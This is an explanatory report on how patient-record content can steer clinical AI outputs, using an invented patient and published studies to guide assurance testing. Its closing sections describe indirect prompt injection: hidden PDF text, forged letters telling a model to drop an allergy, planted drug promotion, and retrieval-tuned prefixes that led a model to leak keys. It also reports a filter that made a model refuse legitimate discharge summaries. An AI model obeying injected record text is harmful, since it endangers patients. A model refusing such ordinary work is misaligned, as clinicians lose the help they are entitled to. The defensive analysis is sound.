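# How patient record content influences clinical AI outputs, and how assurance should test it

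## What do clinical AI tools read, and which record content should change what they write?

Clinical AI tools are software that uses a large language model to read patient information and write text for care, such as a discharge summary, a referral letter or an answer to a doctor's question about a chart. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Some hospitals now use these tools at scale. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 staff at Duke University's health system in North Carolina used a tool called Scout for 80,465 tasks in eleven months.

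A clinical AI tool's output depends on the patient record, which many people write in. Some entries are wrong or out of date, and someone could add one to mislead the software. The tool would be useless if the record didn't change its output, but not everything in the record should change it.

Consider an invented patient, Mrs Hale, aged 74, who spent five days in hospital in November 2026 with pneumonia. Her record includes these entries:

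| Entry | Author and date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy list | Pharmacist, 2009 | Penicillin: rash and facial swelling |
| Admission note | Emergency doctor, 9 November 2026 | Right-sided pneumonia; doxycycline, in view of the allergy |
| Scanned letter | Cardiologist at another hospital, October 2026; a clerk scanned it on 10 November | Mild heart failure; GP to arrange a repeat echocardiogram (a heart ultrasound) in January; "no known drug allergies" |
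| Ward round note | Junior doctor, 11 November 2026 | Breathing better; then a paragraph copied forward from an admission in February 2024, with a plan to continue apixaban for a clot in the leg |

From these a tool drafts a discharge summary:

> Mrs Hale, 74, came in with right-sided pneumonia and recovered on doxycycline. Allergies: penicillin (facial swelling). Continue apixaban for leg clot. GP to arrange repeat echocardiogram in January.

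The apixaban line is dangerously wrong. Mrs Hale finished her course of this blood thinner in August 2024, and a GP who trusted the summary might restart it. Yet the line is faithful to a note that a doctor filed during this admission. Real tools have made similar errors. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) first asked a model for one-sentence summaries of emergency patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and it attributed events from earlier admissions to the current visit. They reduced the problem by adding worked examples to the prompt.

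### From record to draft

Clinical AI tools first select entries from the record, and few take the whole record. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust in London that started with every document from the hospital stay. After a first round, the team dropped some nursing notes and board-round notes because its doctors thought them less informative. Doctors then refused to sign 7 of 39 summaries, down from 20 of 43, but the team had also changed the prompt and let doctors answer "yes, with minor changes".

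Other tools read less of the record. UC San Diego Health ran the chart-review tool in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* inside its record system. The tool read only discharge summaries and notes by emergency and outpatient physicians, and its input and output together were limited to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). At UCSF, Golchini and colleagues let the model choose from a list of note titles. It selected about half of the notes listed, and selected progress notes in only 19% of cases. Mrs Hale's stale paragraph is in a progress note, so a selection like that might well have missed it, along with whatever else the junior doctor wrote that day.

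Retrieval is any step that selects which entries or documents to give the model, often by similarity. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of models on long patient histories, the software turned the question and each passage of the record into a vector (a list of numbers), scored each passage by how closely its vector's direction matched the question's, and kept the ten best matches. One variant favoured recent passages by multiplying each score by $1 + 0.3p$, where $p$ rises in even steps from 0 for the oldest passage to 1 for the newest, so the newest passage's score increased by 30%.

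Suppose the copied apixaban paragraph scores 0.65 for similarity and the 2024 clinic note recording the end of the course scores 0.70. The clinic note ranks higher until dates are weighted too. The copied paragraph is dated this week, which raises its score to nearly 0.85, while the clinic note, a third of the way along the timeline, reaches only 0.77. Weighting by date is generally sensible, but it fails when old text is copied forward under a new date.

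A cut-off date can do the same thing more bluntly. Scout searches a record in several steps, across notes, results, medications and, if the user wishes, records from other hospitals. Between May and July 2026, the Duke team replaced the option to search a patient's full history with a two-year window. Cost was a consideration, as the median task cost \$1.51 over a full history and \$0.13 over a 30-day window. For Mrs Hale, a two-year window would leave out the 2024 admission and the clinic note in which her apixaban was stopped, but would still include the paragraph the junior doctor pasted in on 11 November.

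Next the software combines the selected entries with the developer's instructions and the user's request to form the context, which is all the text and images that the model receives for one task. In the Imperial pipeline, code removed formatting, joined the notes in the order staff had created them and placed them in a prompt template. If the notes were too long for the model, the code split them into five overlapping parts and prompted the model to delete repetition without changing the wording. The shortened version replaced the notes, so for those patients a model had already edited the record before the summary began. At UCSF, the worked examples came from the three most similar earlier cases, so the context also included sentences about other patients.

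Last, the model generates the draft one token at a time, predicting each token from the context and the text it has already generated.

### Why instructions and record text run together

Older software keeps commands and content apart. For example, a programmer can send a database a query and a patient's surname separately, and the database will never run the surname as a command, whatever characters it contains. Language models have no separate channel for content. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

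In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty to the model's first layer, which converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A given word gets the same vector whether it appears in the developer's instructions or in a scanned letter, so the model has to infer from context which words are instructions to follow and which are data to process. They rotate the vectors of all data tokens by a fixed angle, which distinguishes them from instructions from the start, and then train the model further to use that difference. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested models and found none that reliably separated instructions from data.

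Developers of ordinary models put markers around the record text, state in the prompt which part is data, and train the model on an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and both take priority over text from outside. These measures change the model's behaviour, but the hierarchy helps only if the model correctly identifies where a piece of text came from. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes attacks that exploit this dependence by making outside text look as though it came from a more privileged source.

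Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input to change its output. It is direct if the attacker types the text into the tool as its user, and indirect if the text arrives in data that the tool processes for someone else. An attacker using indirect injection needs no access to the tool. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists imported clinical notes and external documents as possible routes into a tool that reads records. Mrs Hale's scanned letter would be one such route.

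### Why the same record gives different drafts

If the tool is run twice on Mrs Hale's record, the two drafts may differ even though the record hasn't changed. One reason is that the software is designed to pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one.

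That often leaves some variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, traces it to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0 instead of 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the sums. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the text then continues from a different word.

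Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, saw this happen with two small models on their own computer. At temperature zero, with nothing else running, twenty identical requests always produced twenty identical answers. With other traffic on the machine, four of twelve test settings produced more than one answer. The researchers also asked the models to place orders in a simulated record system, five times per task. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model's orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything, and in 28 of those tasks they differed in a code, a recorded value or a dose. These rates come from small, compressed models, and the researchers do not generalise from them. Commercial models can vary too. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports varying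 results from several of them on identical notes, and one, Claude Opus 4.8, did not accept a temperature setting through the service used.

A single pair of drafts therefore proves little. If apixaban appears in the draft with the copied paragraph and is missing from the draft without it, the paragraph may be responsible, or the second run may have come out differently anyway. *Instability Floors* (2026) likewise argues that auditors testing clinical AI for bias need to know how much the output varies when the input stays the same before they attribute a change to the input.

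### Who writes in the record, and what the model learns about them

Hospital clinicians write most, but not all, of what these tools read. Other organisations send letters and results. In *Prompt injection attacks* (2025), Armitage, a GP, describes software agents that process a practice's incoming correspondence and could book tests based on it. Patients contribute through portals and messages. *Clinical Assistant for Remote Engagement Link (CARE-link)* (2026) describes a record system for diabetes clinics that adds patients' WhatsApp messages to the record and feeds chat logs and patient data into later prompts as a kind of memory. Monitors and laboratory machines also add readings that no person wrote.

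AI tools also write in the record. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that drafts discharge summaries at a Dutch academic hospital. The tool comes from Epic, a large supplier of record systems. In routine use there, doctors must review its drafts, which they can edit. The approved text becomes part of the record, and the tools at UC San Diego and UCSF both take past discharge summaries as input. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi (2026) describes a hypothetical attack that uses the same route through AI scribes, which ordinarily turn a recorded consultation into a note that later tools read. If a tired doctor signs Mrs Hale's draft without correcting the apixaban error, the error will carry a signature and a new date, so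 it will appear more reliable in the next tool's input than it did in this one's.

Clinicians weigh a record entry partly by who or what wrote it, when, and which system it came through. How much of this provenance reaches the model varies. Epic's tool passed along each note's author, co-signer, professional role, service and date. The Imperial pipeline lost its timestamps when the hospital anonymised the notes for research, and the model then had trouble putting events in order. Carenzo and colleagues expect live use to avoid this. Scout attaches a citation to each claim so that users can open the source note. This helps the person checking the draft, but only after the model has weighed the evidence.

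Even full labels describe a whole note, not the individual paragraphs inside it. Mrs Hale's outdated plan appears under a junior doctor's name and the date 11 November 2026, and her cardiologist's letter may appear under the name of the clerk who scanned it. Labels are also just text once they are in the context, so a forger could imitate one within a document.

Some facts never reach the model. In the Dutch study, vital signs, laboratory results and imaging findings reached it only if someone had written them in a note. Mehri and colleagues do not list the allergy record among the tool's inputs, so in a tool with a similar design, Mrs Hale's allergy might reach the model only if the emergency doctor had mentioned it.

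### Warranted influence and steering

Warranted influence is a change in output that a competent clinician would also make on reading the same entry. Steering is a change that record content causes but should not. Neither definition depends on motive, so a shortcut taken in good faith can steer a tool, and so can an engineering accident. In the Imperial project, the cloud provider's default filter blocked prompts whose language it classed as violent, and the model returned refusals until the team changed the filter. Those refusals were steering, since a doctor would still write a discharge summary for a patient whose notes described an assault.

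Suppose a nurse adds on 12 November that Mrs Hale came out in a widespread rash after her doxycycline. The draft must now report the reaction and say what the team did about the antibiotic. Assurance therefore shouldn't require the output to stay the same whenever content is added to the record, a standard that a tool would meet by ignoring the record. The draft could also change too much, for example by dropping the echocardiogram from the plan because of the rash.

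Suppose a note calls Mrs Hale dramatic and attention-seeking about her breathlessness. A careful clinician would keep the symptom and discard the adjectives. If the draft plays down the breathlessness or omits the follow-up, the remark has influenced it. Facts recorded alongside such a remark may still matter. If the same author had noted that she refused two doses of antibiotic, the GP would want to know. Golchini and colleagues found that the model's summaries were often more neutral in phrasing than the physicians' own. That is welcome, but a neutral summary could still omit something because of the remark, so the comparison has to cover clinical content as well as tone. Measuring how far such wording changes outputs in practice requires experiments.

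If a line in the scanned letter told any automated reader to leave out the penicillin allergy, a clinician would disregard it and probably ask who had put it there. If the allergy disappears from the tool's draft, that is steering, by indirect prompt injection. A rule that the tool must disregard every instruction in a record would ruin the summary, because records are full of instructions, such as "repeat the bloods in a week", "stop the aspirin" and "GP to arrange an echocardiogram". Mrs Hale's draft is right to include the last of these, because it reports the cardiologist's request to the person who should act on it. But the tool must not obey text in the record as though it came from the tool's developer or user, and a sentence's grammar is not enough to tell whether the tool is reporting it or obeying it.

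The mistaken diagnosis is harder to judge. On 10 November a registrar writes that Mrs Hale has a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. A scan that evening shows no clot, but nobody corrects the note. A competent clinician who read only the note would put the embolism in the summary. One who had also read the scan report would leave it out or say that it was suspected and excluded. So whether the note's influence is warranted depends on what else the imagined clinician has read. Golchini and colleagues gave their reviewers the same notes that the model had been offered. That is a fair way to judge a model but a poor way to judge a product that never passes the scan report to its model, because the selection step also affects the patient. For assurance, meaning the evidence that justifies confidence in a tool, it is better to compare the tool with a clinician who has the whole record open.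 By that measure the apixaban line is steering, because the 2024 clinic note was in the record.

Even the whole record does not always determine what the tool should write. In three of the nine test cases at Imperial, the doctors who reviewed the summaries said they would have needed to ask the treating team because the notes held too little information. Specialties also disagree. Carenzo and colleagues mention renal and cardiology teams with conflicting plans, which the model had difficulty reconciling. If Mrs Hale had never had the scan, some doctors would repeat the registrar's diagnosis and others would hedge it. The standard in such cases should be a range of acceptable drafts, which would clearly include one that attributes the suspicion to the registrar and gives the date.

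An attacker could write the registrar's sentence word for word, and the model would receive the same text. A manipulated entry is one that somebody has added or altered to change what the tool writes. A persuasive entry is a manipulated entry that contains no instruction and reads like a clinical judgment. If nothing else in the record contradicts the forgery, a competent clinician would believe it too. Under the definition, the tool has then done what a good doctor would have done, even though the patient is harmed, and the remedy is to control who can write to the record. If the scan report or the author's identity would have made a clinician doubt the entry, the tool should have registered that doubt too, and a test can fairly require it to.

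All of this concerns influence at the time of use, through the context. Training-data poisoning is a different problem, in which someone plants malicious examples in the data a model learns from. Abtahi explains that it corrupts what the model has learned rather than one particular output. Removing the scanned letter from Mrs Hale's context ends its influence on her summary, but a poisoned model could mislead her doctors even if nothing were wrong with her record. Comparing drafts from two versions of that record might not reveal the problem, because the same corrupted model would have written both. Goh and colleagues assign that risk to checks before deployment on where a model and its training data came from.

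## How much do wording, patient descriptions and honest mistakes in records change the output?

In one experiment, rewording patients' messages without changing their medical content changed language models' advice about home care in roughly 7 more cases per hundred than repeating the original message did. In another, labels such as "unhoused" or "high-income" also changed the advice, most of all on mental health. The effect of false statements is harder to quantify, because a model that repeats one may be summarising the record faithfully. Most of these experiments used invented cases, patient messages or exam questions, and models that have since been replaced. They show which features of a text can change the output, but their percentages are poor estimates for a current tool reading a hospital record.

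### How much of the record the tool reads

An entry can influence a draft only if the tool reads it, and records are long. According to *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, one in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record of about 206,000 words. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint about an Epic summary tool in a group of seven hospitals. Across 706 summaries, the tool drew on an average of 5.8% of each patient's notes.

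The percentage alone doesn't prove Yesil Science's claim that this is cherry-picking. A tool writing Mrs Hale's discharge summary could safely skip hundreds of notes like the one on her 2015 cataract operation, but it would need to read the 2024 clinic note that ended her apixaban. The low percentage also makes test results harder to interpret. If the tool chose notes at random, a false detail planted in one note would reach the model about once in 17 attempts, so an unchanged draft would usually mean only that the tool hadn't read that note.

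In the same preprint, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries matched in meaning. Some of the differences were warranted if new notes arrived between runs. The rest are run-to-run variation, and that much variation could easily hide the effect of a single entry.

Stanford Health Care piloted a different tool for ten weeks with 11 hospital doctors. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since superseded. TechTarget reports that the tool writes a first draft each night from the patient's history, physical examination and latest note, then revises it against the notes in date order. For Mrs Hale, the first draft could include the copied apixaban paragraph, which the revision step would then have to remove. According to epocrates, missing information was the most common problem in the pilot (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%), while made-up content was rare (2%). Some of the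 missing items were laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes, and others were events after the overnight draft.

### Typing errors, tone and length

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages in nine ways without changing the medical facts. For example, they added typing errors or extra spaces, put the text in capitals, made the writer sound unsure or dramatic, and swapped the patient's gender. They used 61 cancer cases, with patient summaries GPT-4 had written, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. They had already removed cases in which gender was medically relevant.

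They gave every version to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, all since superseded. Software extracted three yes-or-no answers from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or be given a test, referral or other resource. Because answers can vary between runs of the same message, the researchers also re-ran the original messages and subtracted the changes that produced. If advice changed in 10 of 100 cases on a re-run and in 23 after a rewrite, the rewrite would score 13 percentage points.

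These are some of the results for advice on managing at home, averaged over the four models:

| Change to the text | Extra changes in advice (percentage points) | Extra cases wrongly switched to home care (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Unsure language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
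| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Clinicians' answers, available for most of the cases, determined which switches were wrong. Overall accuracy did not change, so other errors must have become less common as these increased. A test that compared only overall accuracy would have missed the patients whom the models began wrongly advising to stay at home. Extra spaces also produced about 7% more errors for women than for men.

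Gourabathina and colleagues then tried seven of the rewrites on 1,333 cases, most of them from medical licensing exams, and the models' diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. Typing errors reduced accuracy as much as the other changes did. However, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4's score on clinical questions held steady when three characters were altered. The two studies used different tasks, neither used hospital records, and both tested only errors that left the meaning intact. One wrong character in a drug chart can turn 5 mg into 50 mg, and the output should then change, at least to include a query about the dose.

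Gourabathina and colleagues claim that such rewrites change replies, but not that a given rewrite will reliably push advice in one direction. A language model wrote the dramatic, unsure and gender-changed versions, so some of the effect may come from the model's phrasing rather than from anything real patients do.

Would people do better? Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, put the same three questions to 36 medical students and to the same families of models, using 800 texts made from 200 cases. They conclude that gender and tone affected the models more than the students. Their measure was mutual information, which expresses how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the rewritten ones:

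$$I=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $a$ is the answer to the original, $b$ is the answer to the rewrite, and each is yes or no. The base of the logarithm sets only the unit, here bits. This score can't be high when nearly all the answers are the same, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommends it in 2 of 100 cases, and picks the same two after the rewrite, would score 0.14 bits although none of its answers changed. Students who recommend it in 40 cases and switch in 15, equally in both directions, would score 0.37. The models' low scores may therefore partly reflect uniform caution. Counting the answers that change and subtracting the number that change on a re-run, as *The Medium is the Message* does, gives a clearer answer.

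The students' advice did change with the format. Two AI agents acted out a consultation from each of 100 exam-type cases, and GPT-4 then summarised the simulated patient's replies. Students who read these summaries recommended home care over 30% more often, and tests or other resources about 20% less often, than students who read the original cases. The models' averages barely changed. One explanation Gourabathina and colleagues offer is that the AI-written versions left out or obscured clinical details. For instance, a summary of what a patient says is likely to omit examination findings, and a student who sees a milder case has good reason to give milder advice. A doctor who reads a tool's draft instead of the notes could miss details in the same way.

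Changes in wording had smaller effects in a study of real records. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients who were having breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The models received the whole record, without a retrieval step, and each question came in two wordings. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-70B (released in 2024 and since superseded), was right 95.3% of the time, and its answers to the two wordings agreed in meaning in 97.3% of cases. In just under 1% of responses, one wording led to a correct answer and the other to a clinically significant error. The wording changed in the questions, not the records, so these results measure sensitivity to the request. Much of the difference from the studies of patient messages may arise because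 looking up a fact with a definite answer is easier than deciding whether someone should stay at home.

The better models were slightly less accurate on longer records. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was 96.4% on the shortest quarter of the records and 93.8% on the longest quarter. The longer records came from different patients and had a different mix of questions, so length may not be the whole cause. The longest record had 26,739 tokens, and one the size of *Moby Dick* would have more than seven times as many. Llama-Poro-2-70B, a model adapted to Finnish, fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records exceeded the length it could handle. If developers haven't allowed for that limit, a tool could work well in a pilot on short stays and fail on the patients with the most history.

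Saukkoriipi and colleagues did not move the same fact to different places in a record, so their results cannot separate the effect of position from that of length. Order may matter, since Alkaeed cites a study of exam questions in which GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 2.8% when the researchers changed only the order of the answer options.

### Descriptions of the patient

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 emergency cases. They made 24 versions of each, one with no description of the patient's background and 23 with a label such as Black, unhoused, bisexual or high-income. Nine other models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, answered four multiple-choice questions about each version, covering urgency, further tests, admission and the need for a mental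 health assessment. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

Urgency hardly changed, and only two models showed significant differences, of about 3%. Advice on mental health changed most, and GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment for an unhoused patient than for the same patient without a label. Income affected testing, and Qwen-2-72B's score for further testing was 7.4% higher when the patient was high-income.

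The journal version, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, was larger. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that it used 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million outputs. Half of the cases were real, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for cases labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for high-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the pattern appeared in all nine models and remained after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons.

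*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* examined three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, and found that their biases varied by model and task. Qwen, for example, suggested lower pain medication needs for women. So a hospital can't assume that a bias measured in one model will be present, or absent, in another.

A difference of this kind can be clinically justified rather than steering. A patient with pneumonia who has nowhere to live may need a longer stay than one with a warm flat and a spouse, and a competent clinician would allow for that. In the 2024 preprint, one small model's score for admission was 13.6% higher for unhoused patients, and some of that might be defensible. Ordering a scan because the patient is rich is much harder to defend. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* says that the differences in the journal version did not match what doctors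 would recommend. For assurance, clinicians still need to judge whether a difference is justified for each label and each decision, since housing can properly affect a discharge plan without being relevant to the choice of antibiotic.

These experiments also measured recommendations, but a discharge summary may contain few. Bias in a summary could be an omitted symptom or a softened follow-up request, which a multiple-choice question would not detect.

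Stigmatising remarks by staff, such as the note that calls Mrs Hale attention-seeking, are a related problem. The closest evidence is from *The Medium is the Message*, where dramatic language had the largest effect of any rewrite and wrongly moved patients towards home care. However, that language was in the patient's own words. A clinician's remark could well have a larger effect because it is a professional judgment, or a smaller one if models have learned to discount such remarks. Only comparing records with and without the remark would settle this.

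### False and outdated statements

*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries (2025)* tested how someone else's opinion in the prompt affects answers to questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. GPT-4o, since superseded, was less accurate when the prompt stated the opinion assertively, and the paper advises users to hedge.

Doctors control the wording of their own prompts but not of the existing record. When clinicians hedge in notes, they often use only a question mark, so "?PE" means a suspected pulmonary embolism. If a colleague retypes this as "PE", the suspicion becomes a diagnosis, and a model that gives more weight to confident statements will be more likely to include it in the draft. This is an extrapolation from exam questions, which each contain one short case, whereas a record may also contain the scan that disproves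 the diagnosis.

Copied-forward text is a different hazard because it was usually true once. Part of the risk is that it distracts the model. Alkaeed cites an experiment that added irrelevant sentences to clinical questions. Performance fell by 20% for a small Llama 2 model and by 38% for Mistral, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. These are all old models, and an irrelevant sentence is easier to ignore than Mrs Hale's apixaban plan, which concerns the right patient, names a real drug and carries this week's date.

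To reject that plan, a tool has to put events in order. The Finnish study of real records included a question that depended on order, which was whether the patient had received treatment to shrink the tumour before surgery. Accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across the systems tested, the widest spread of any question. The mean was 62.8%, compared with 93.7% for the easiest question. A high overall score did not guarantee a high score on this question.

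Studies of complete summaries usually count the errors that the model introduces. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 real emergency visits at UCSF. Of these, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained made-up information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although most of the errors had little potential for harm. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4. In the 2026 preprint on the Epic tool, an automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or made-up content. The detector had agreed with doctors on about 97% of statements, but that check covered only five summaries.

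The apixaban line could pass checks like these, because a detector that looks for support in the notes will find it in the copied paragraph. A tool could have a hallucination rate of zero and still repeat every outdated plan in the record. To find those errors, a reviewer or a second program has to look for evidence against each statement as well as for it.

### When repeating a false statement is faithful

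Whether a tool should repeat a false statement depends first on what the user asked for. If Mrs Hale's GP asks for a summary of the cardiologist's letter, the summary should include the letter's statement that she has "no known drug allergies". A helpful tool would add that the hospital's allergy list records a reaction to penicillin. If the hospital asks for a discharge summary, repeating the statement without mentioning that reaction would be a dangerous error, because the reader will take it as a fact about Mrs Hale.

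It also depends on what else the record contains. Suppose the cardiologist had wrongly written in the letter that Mrs Hale's father died of a heart attack, and no other entry mentioned him. No reader could detect the mistake from the record. A draft that repeated it, preferably citing the letter, would be faithful to the record, although the letter would still need correcting.

Apixaban is different because the 2024 clinic note contradicts it. A good draft would say:

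> A ward note of 11 November lists apixaban for a leg clot, but a 2024 clinic note records that the course was complete. Please confirm before prescribing.

This is better than leaving the drug out without saying so. The tool could be wrong about which entry is current, because Mrs Hale might have had a second clot that only the junior doctor knew about. A silent correction would hide the disagreement from the one person able to resolve it. The same applies to an entry that conflicts with medical knowledge rather than with another entry. If a note gave her doxycycline dose as 1,000 mg, ten times a usual dose, the tool should neither repeat the number as routine nor change it to 100 mg. She may have received 1,000 mg.

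*AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, a physician's opinion article (Bahamonde, 2026), distinguishes between what someone observed, inferred and verified, and points out that unverified information is not necessarily false. The registrar inferred the pulmonary embolism, so a draft that drops the word "suspected" turns an inference into a finding. The opposite mistake is to leave out whatever is unconfirmed. If Mrs Hale says she has been dizzy since Tuesday and no clinician has examined her for it, the summary should still include the dizziness as something she reported.

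However, a tool can't flag every contradiction. Long records contain many trivial ones, such as two heights a centimetre apart or a birthplace that changes between clinics, and doctors would soon stop reading a draft that listed them all. A workable rule is to flag a conflict when the reader might act differently depending on which entry is right. The conflicts over apixaban, the penicillin allergy and the embolism all qualify. Applying the rule takes clinical judgment, and reasonable doctors will disagree about some conflicts, so reviewers should agree on which ones in a test record matter before they see any drafts.

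## Can a manipulated record entry steer the output?

Manipulated record entries have steered a model's output in experiments. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, planted text promoting a blood pressure drug in 50 real discharge summaries and asked a model to recommend one. One type of entry led the model to choose the promoted drug in 35 cases, and another did so in all 50. Researchers have also found weaknesses in products that doctors and patients use, but no published report documents harm to a patient from a manipulated entry.

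A manipulated entry causes harm only if four things happen in turn. An attacker finds a way to write in the record, or in something that feeds it. The tool selects the entry and includes it in the model's context. The model does what the attacker wants. Then a clinician accepts the result.

Suppose someone forges a line in Mrs Hale's scanned letter to remove her penicillin allergy from the discharge summary. If the tool reads the letter half the time, the model drops the allergy in 70% of those drafts, and the doctor misses the omission in 30% of those, about one attempt in ten succeeds (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.1). These numbers are invented for illustration. Most published experiments put the text straight into the model's input and involve no treating clinician, so their success rates correspond to the 70%, not the one in ten.

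### Who could write the entry, and why

Indirect injection requires only the ability to write text that the AI will read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists emails, documents and database records among the places an attacker could put such text, and many people in a hospital can write to at least one of these.

Patients can write portal messages, fill in questionnaires and hand over documents from elsewhere, and some might use these to steer an AI's output. One might want an opioid or a sick note, and another might want a history of heavy drinking left out of a letter to an insurer. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reported a similar attempt in a court case, where a filing contained an instruction for AI models to favour the person who submitted it. In insurance and disability claims, too, a person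 with a stake in the decision supplies some of the papers.

Other organisations send letters and scans. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) points out that outside radiology practices may deliver images on an unprotected disc. It lists cybercriminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors as possible attackers. A company could also try to promote its own product, as in the attack Hauke and colleagues simulated with the blood pressure drug.

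Staff already have permission to write in the record and know what a convincing note looks like. A doctor might manipulate an entry to obscure a mistake, for example. The main deterrent is that record systems usually log who wrote what.

Compromised software is harder to trace. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) notes that prompt injection can result from an ordinary attack that tampers with stored data. A malicious browser extension, one of the examples Clusmann and colleagues give, could instead add text after the record leaves the hospital's system and before it reaches the model. The added text would not appear in Mrs Hale's record, so finding it later would require a copy of what the model received.

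### Instructions, persuasion and hidden text

A manipulated entry can steer the output by including instructions, which the model may follow because models don't reliably separate instructions from data. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this an authority mismatch because text from a source with no authority to direct the system directs it anyway. An attacker can strengthen the effect by making the entry look like official guidance.

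A persuasive entry reads like a clinical judgment, and it works because the model uses it as evidence. A useful tool has to let the record override its general expectations. Most 74-year-olds can take penicillin, but the tool should rely on an entry recording that Mrs Hale can't. A forged entry of this kind exploits this reliance on the record, and software that searches for suspicious commands won't detect it.

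Either kind of text can be hidden from human readers. A PDF can contain text that software extracts but that isn't visible on the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible problems and an invisible sixth. Both solved all six, although they noticed something odd about the document. Images can also contain writing so faint or small that a person overlooks it but a model reads it. Mrs Hale's scanned letter could therefore look normal to the clerk who scans it and the doctor who opens it.

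Hiding the text makes discovery less likely, but it can also weaken the attack. In the oncology study, faint lettering was about as effective as bold lettering against two models and much less effective against the other two.

### Does the entry reach the model?

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work mostly skipped this step. They asked natural questions of 11 standard document collections, on subjects such as news, finance and science. Retrieval by similarity never selected ordinary malicious text, because genuine documents matched the questions better.

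They then put a short string of tokens in front of the malicious text, tuned so that the vector for the whole passage resembled the vector for the question. With this string added, retrieval selected the passage almost every time across eight models for computing the vectors. Tuning cost as little as 21 US cents per question. In a test of the complete attack, one planted email caused a system built on GPT-4o to leak security keys in more than 80% of trials.

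None of these collections held patient records. The attacker also had to know the question in advance and be able to run text through the same vector model. A discharge summary tool might make the question easier to guess, because its developer may have written the same query for every patient.

An attacker may not need to tune a persuasive entry for the search to retrieve it. A search for Mrs Hale's medication should return a forged clinic letter about her blood thinner, because the letter is on that topic. Short records also make retrieval more likely. If a tool keeps the ten best-matching passages from a record of only 40, it retrieves a quarter of the record, and even an irrelevant passage has a fair chance of being included.

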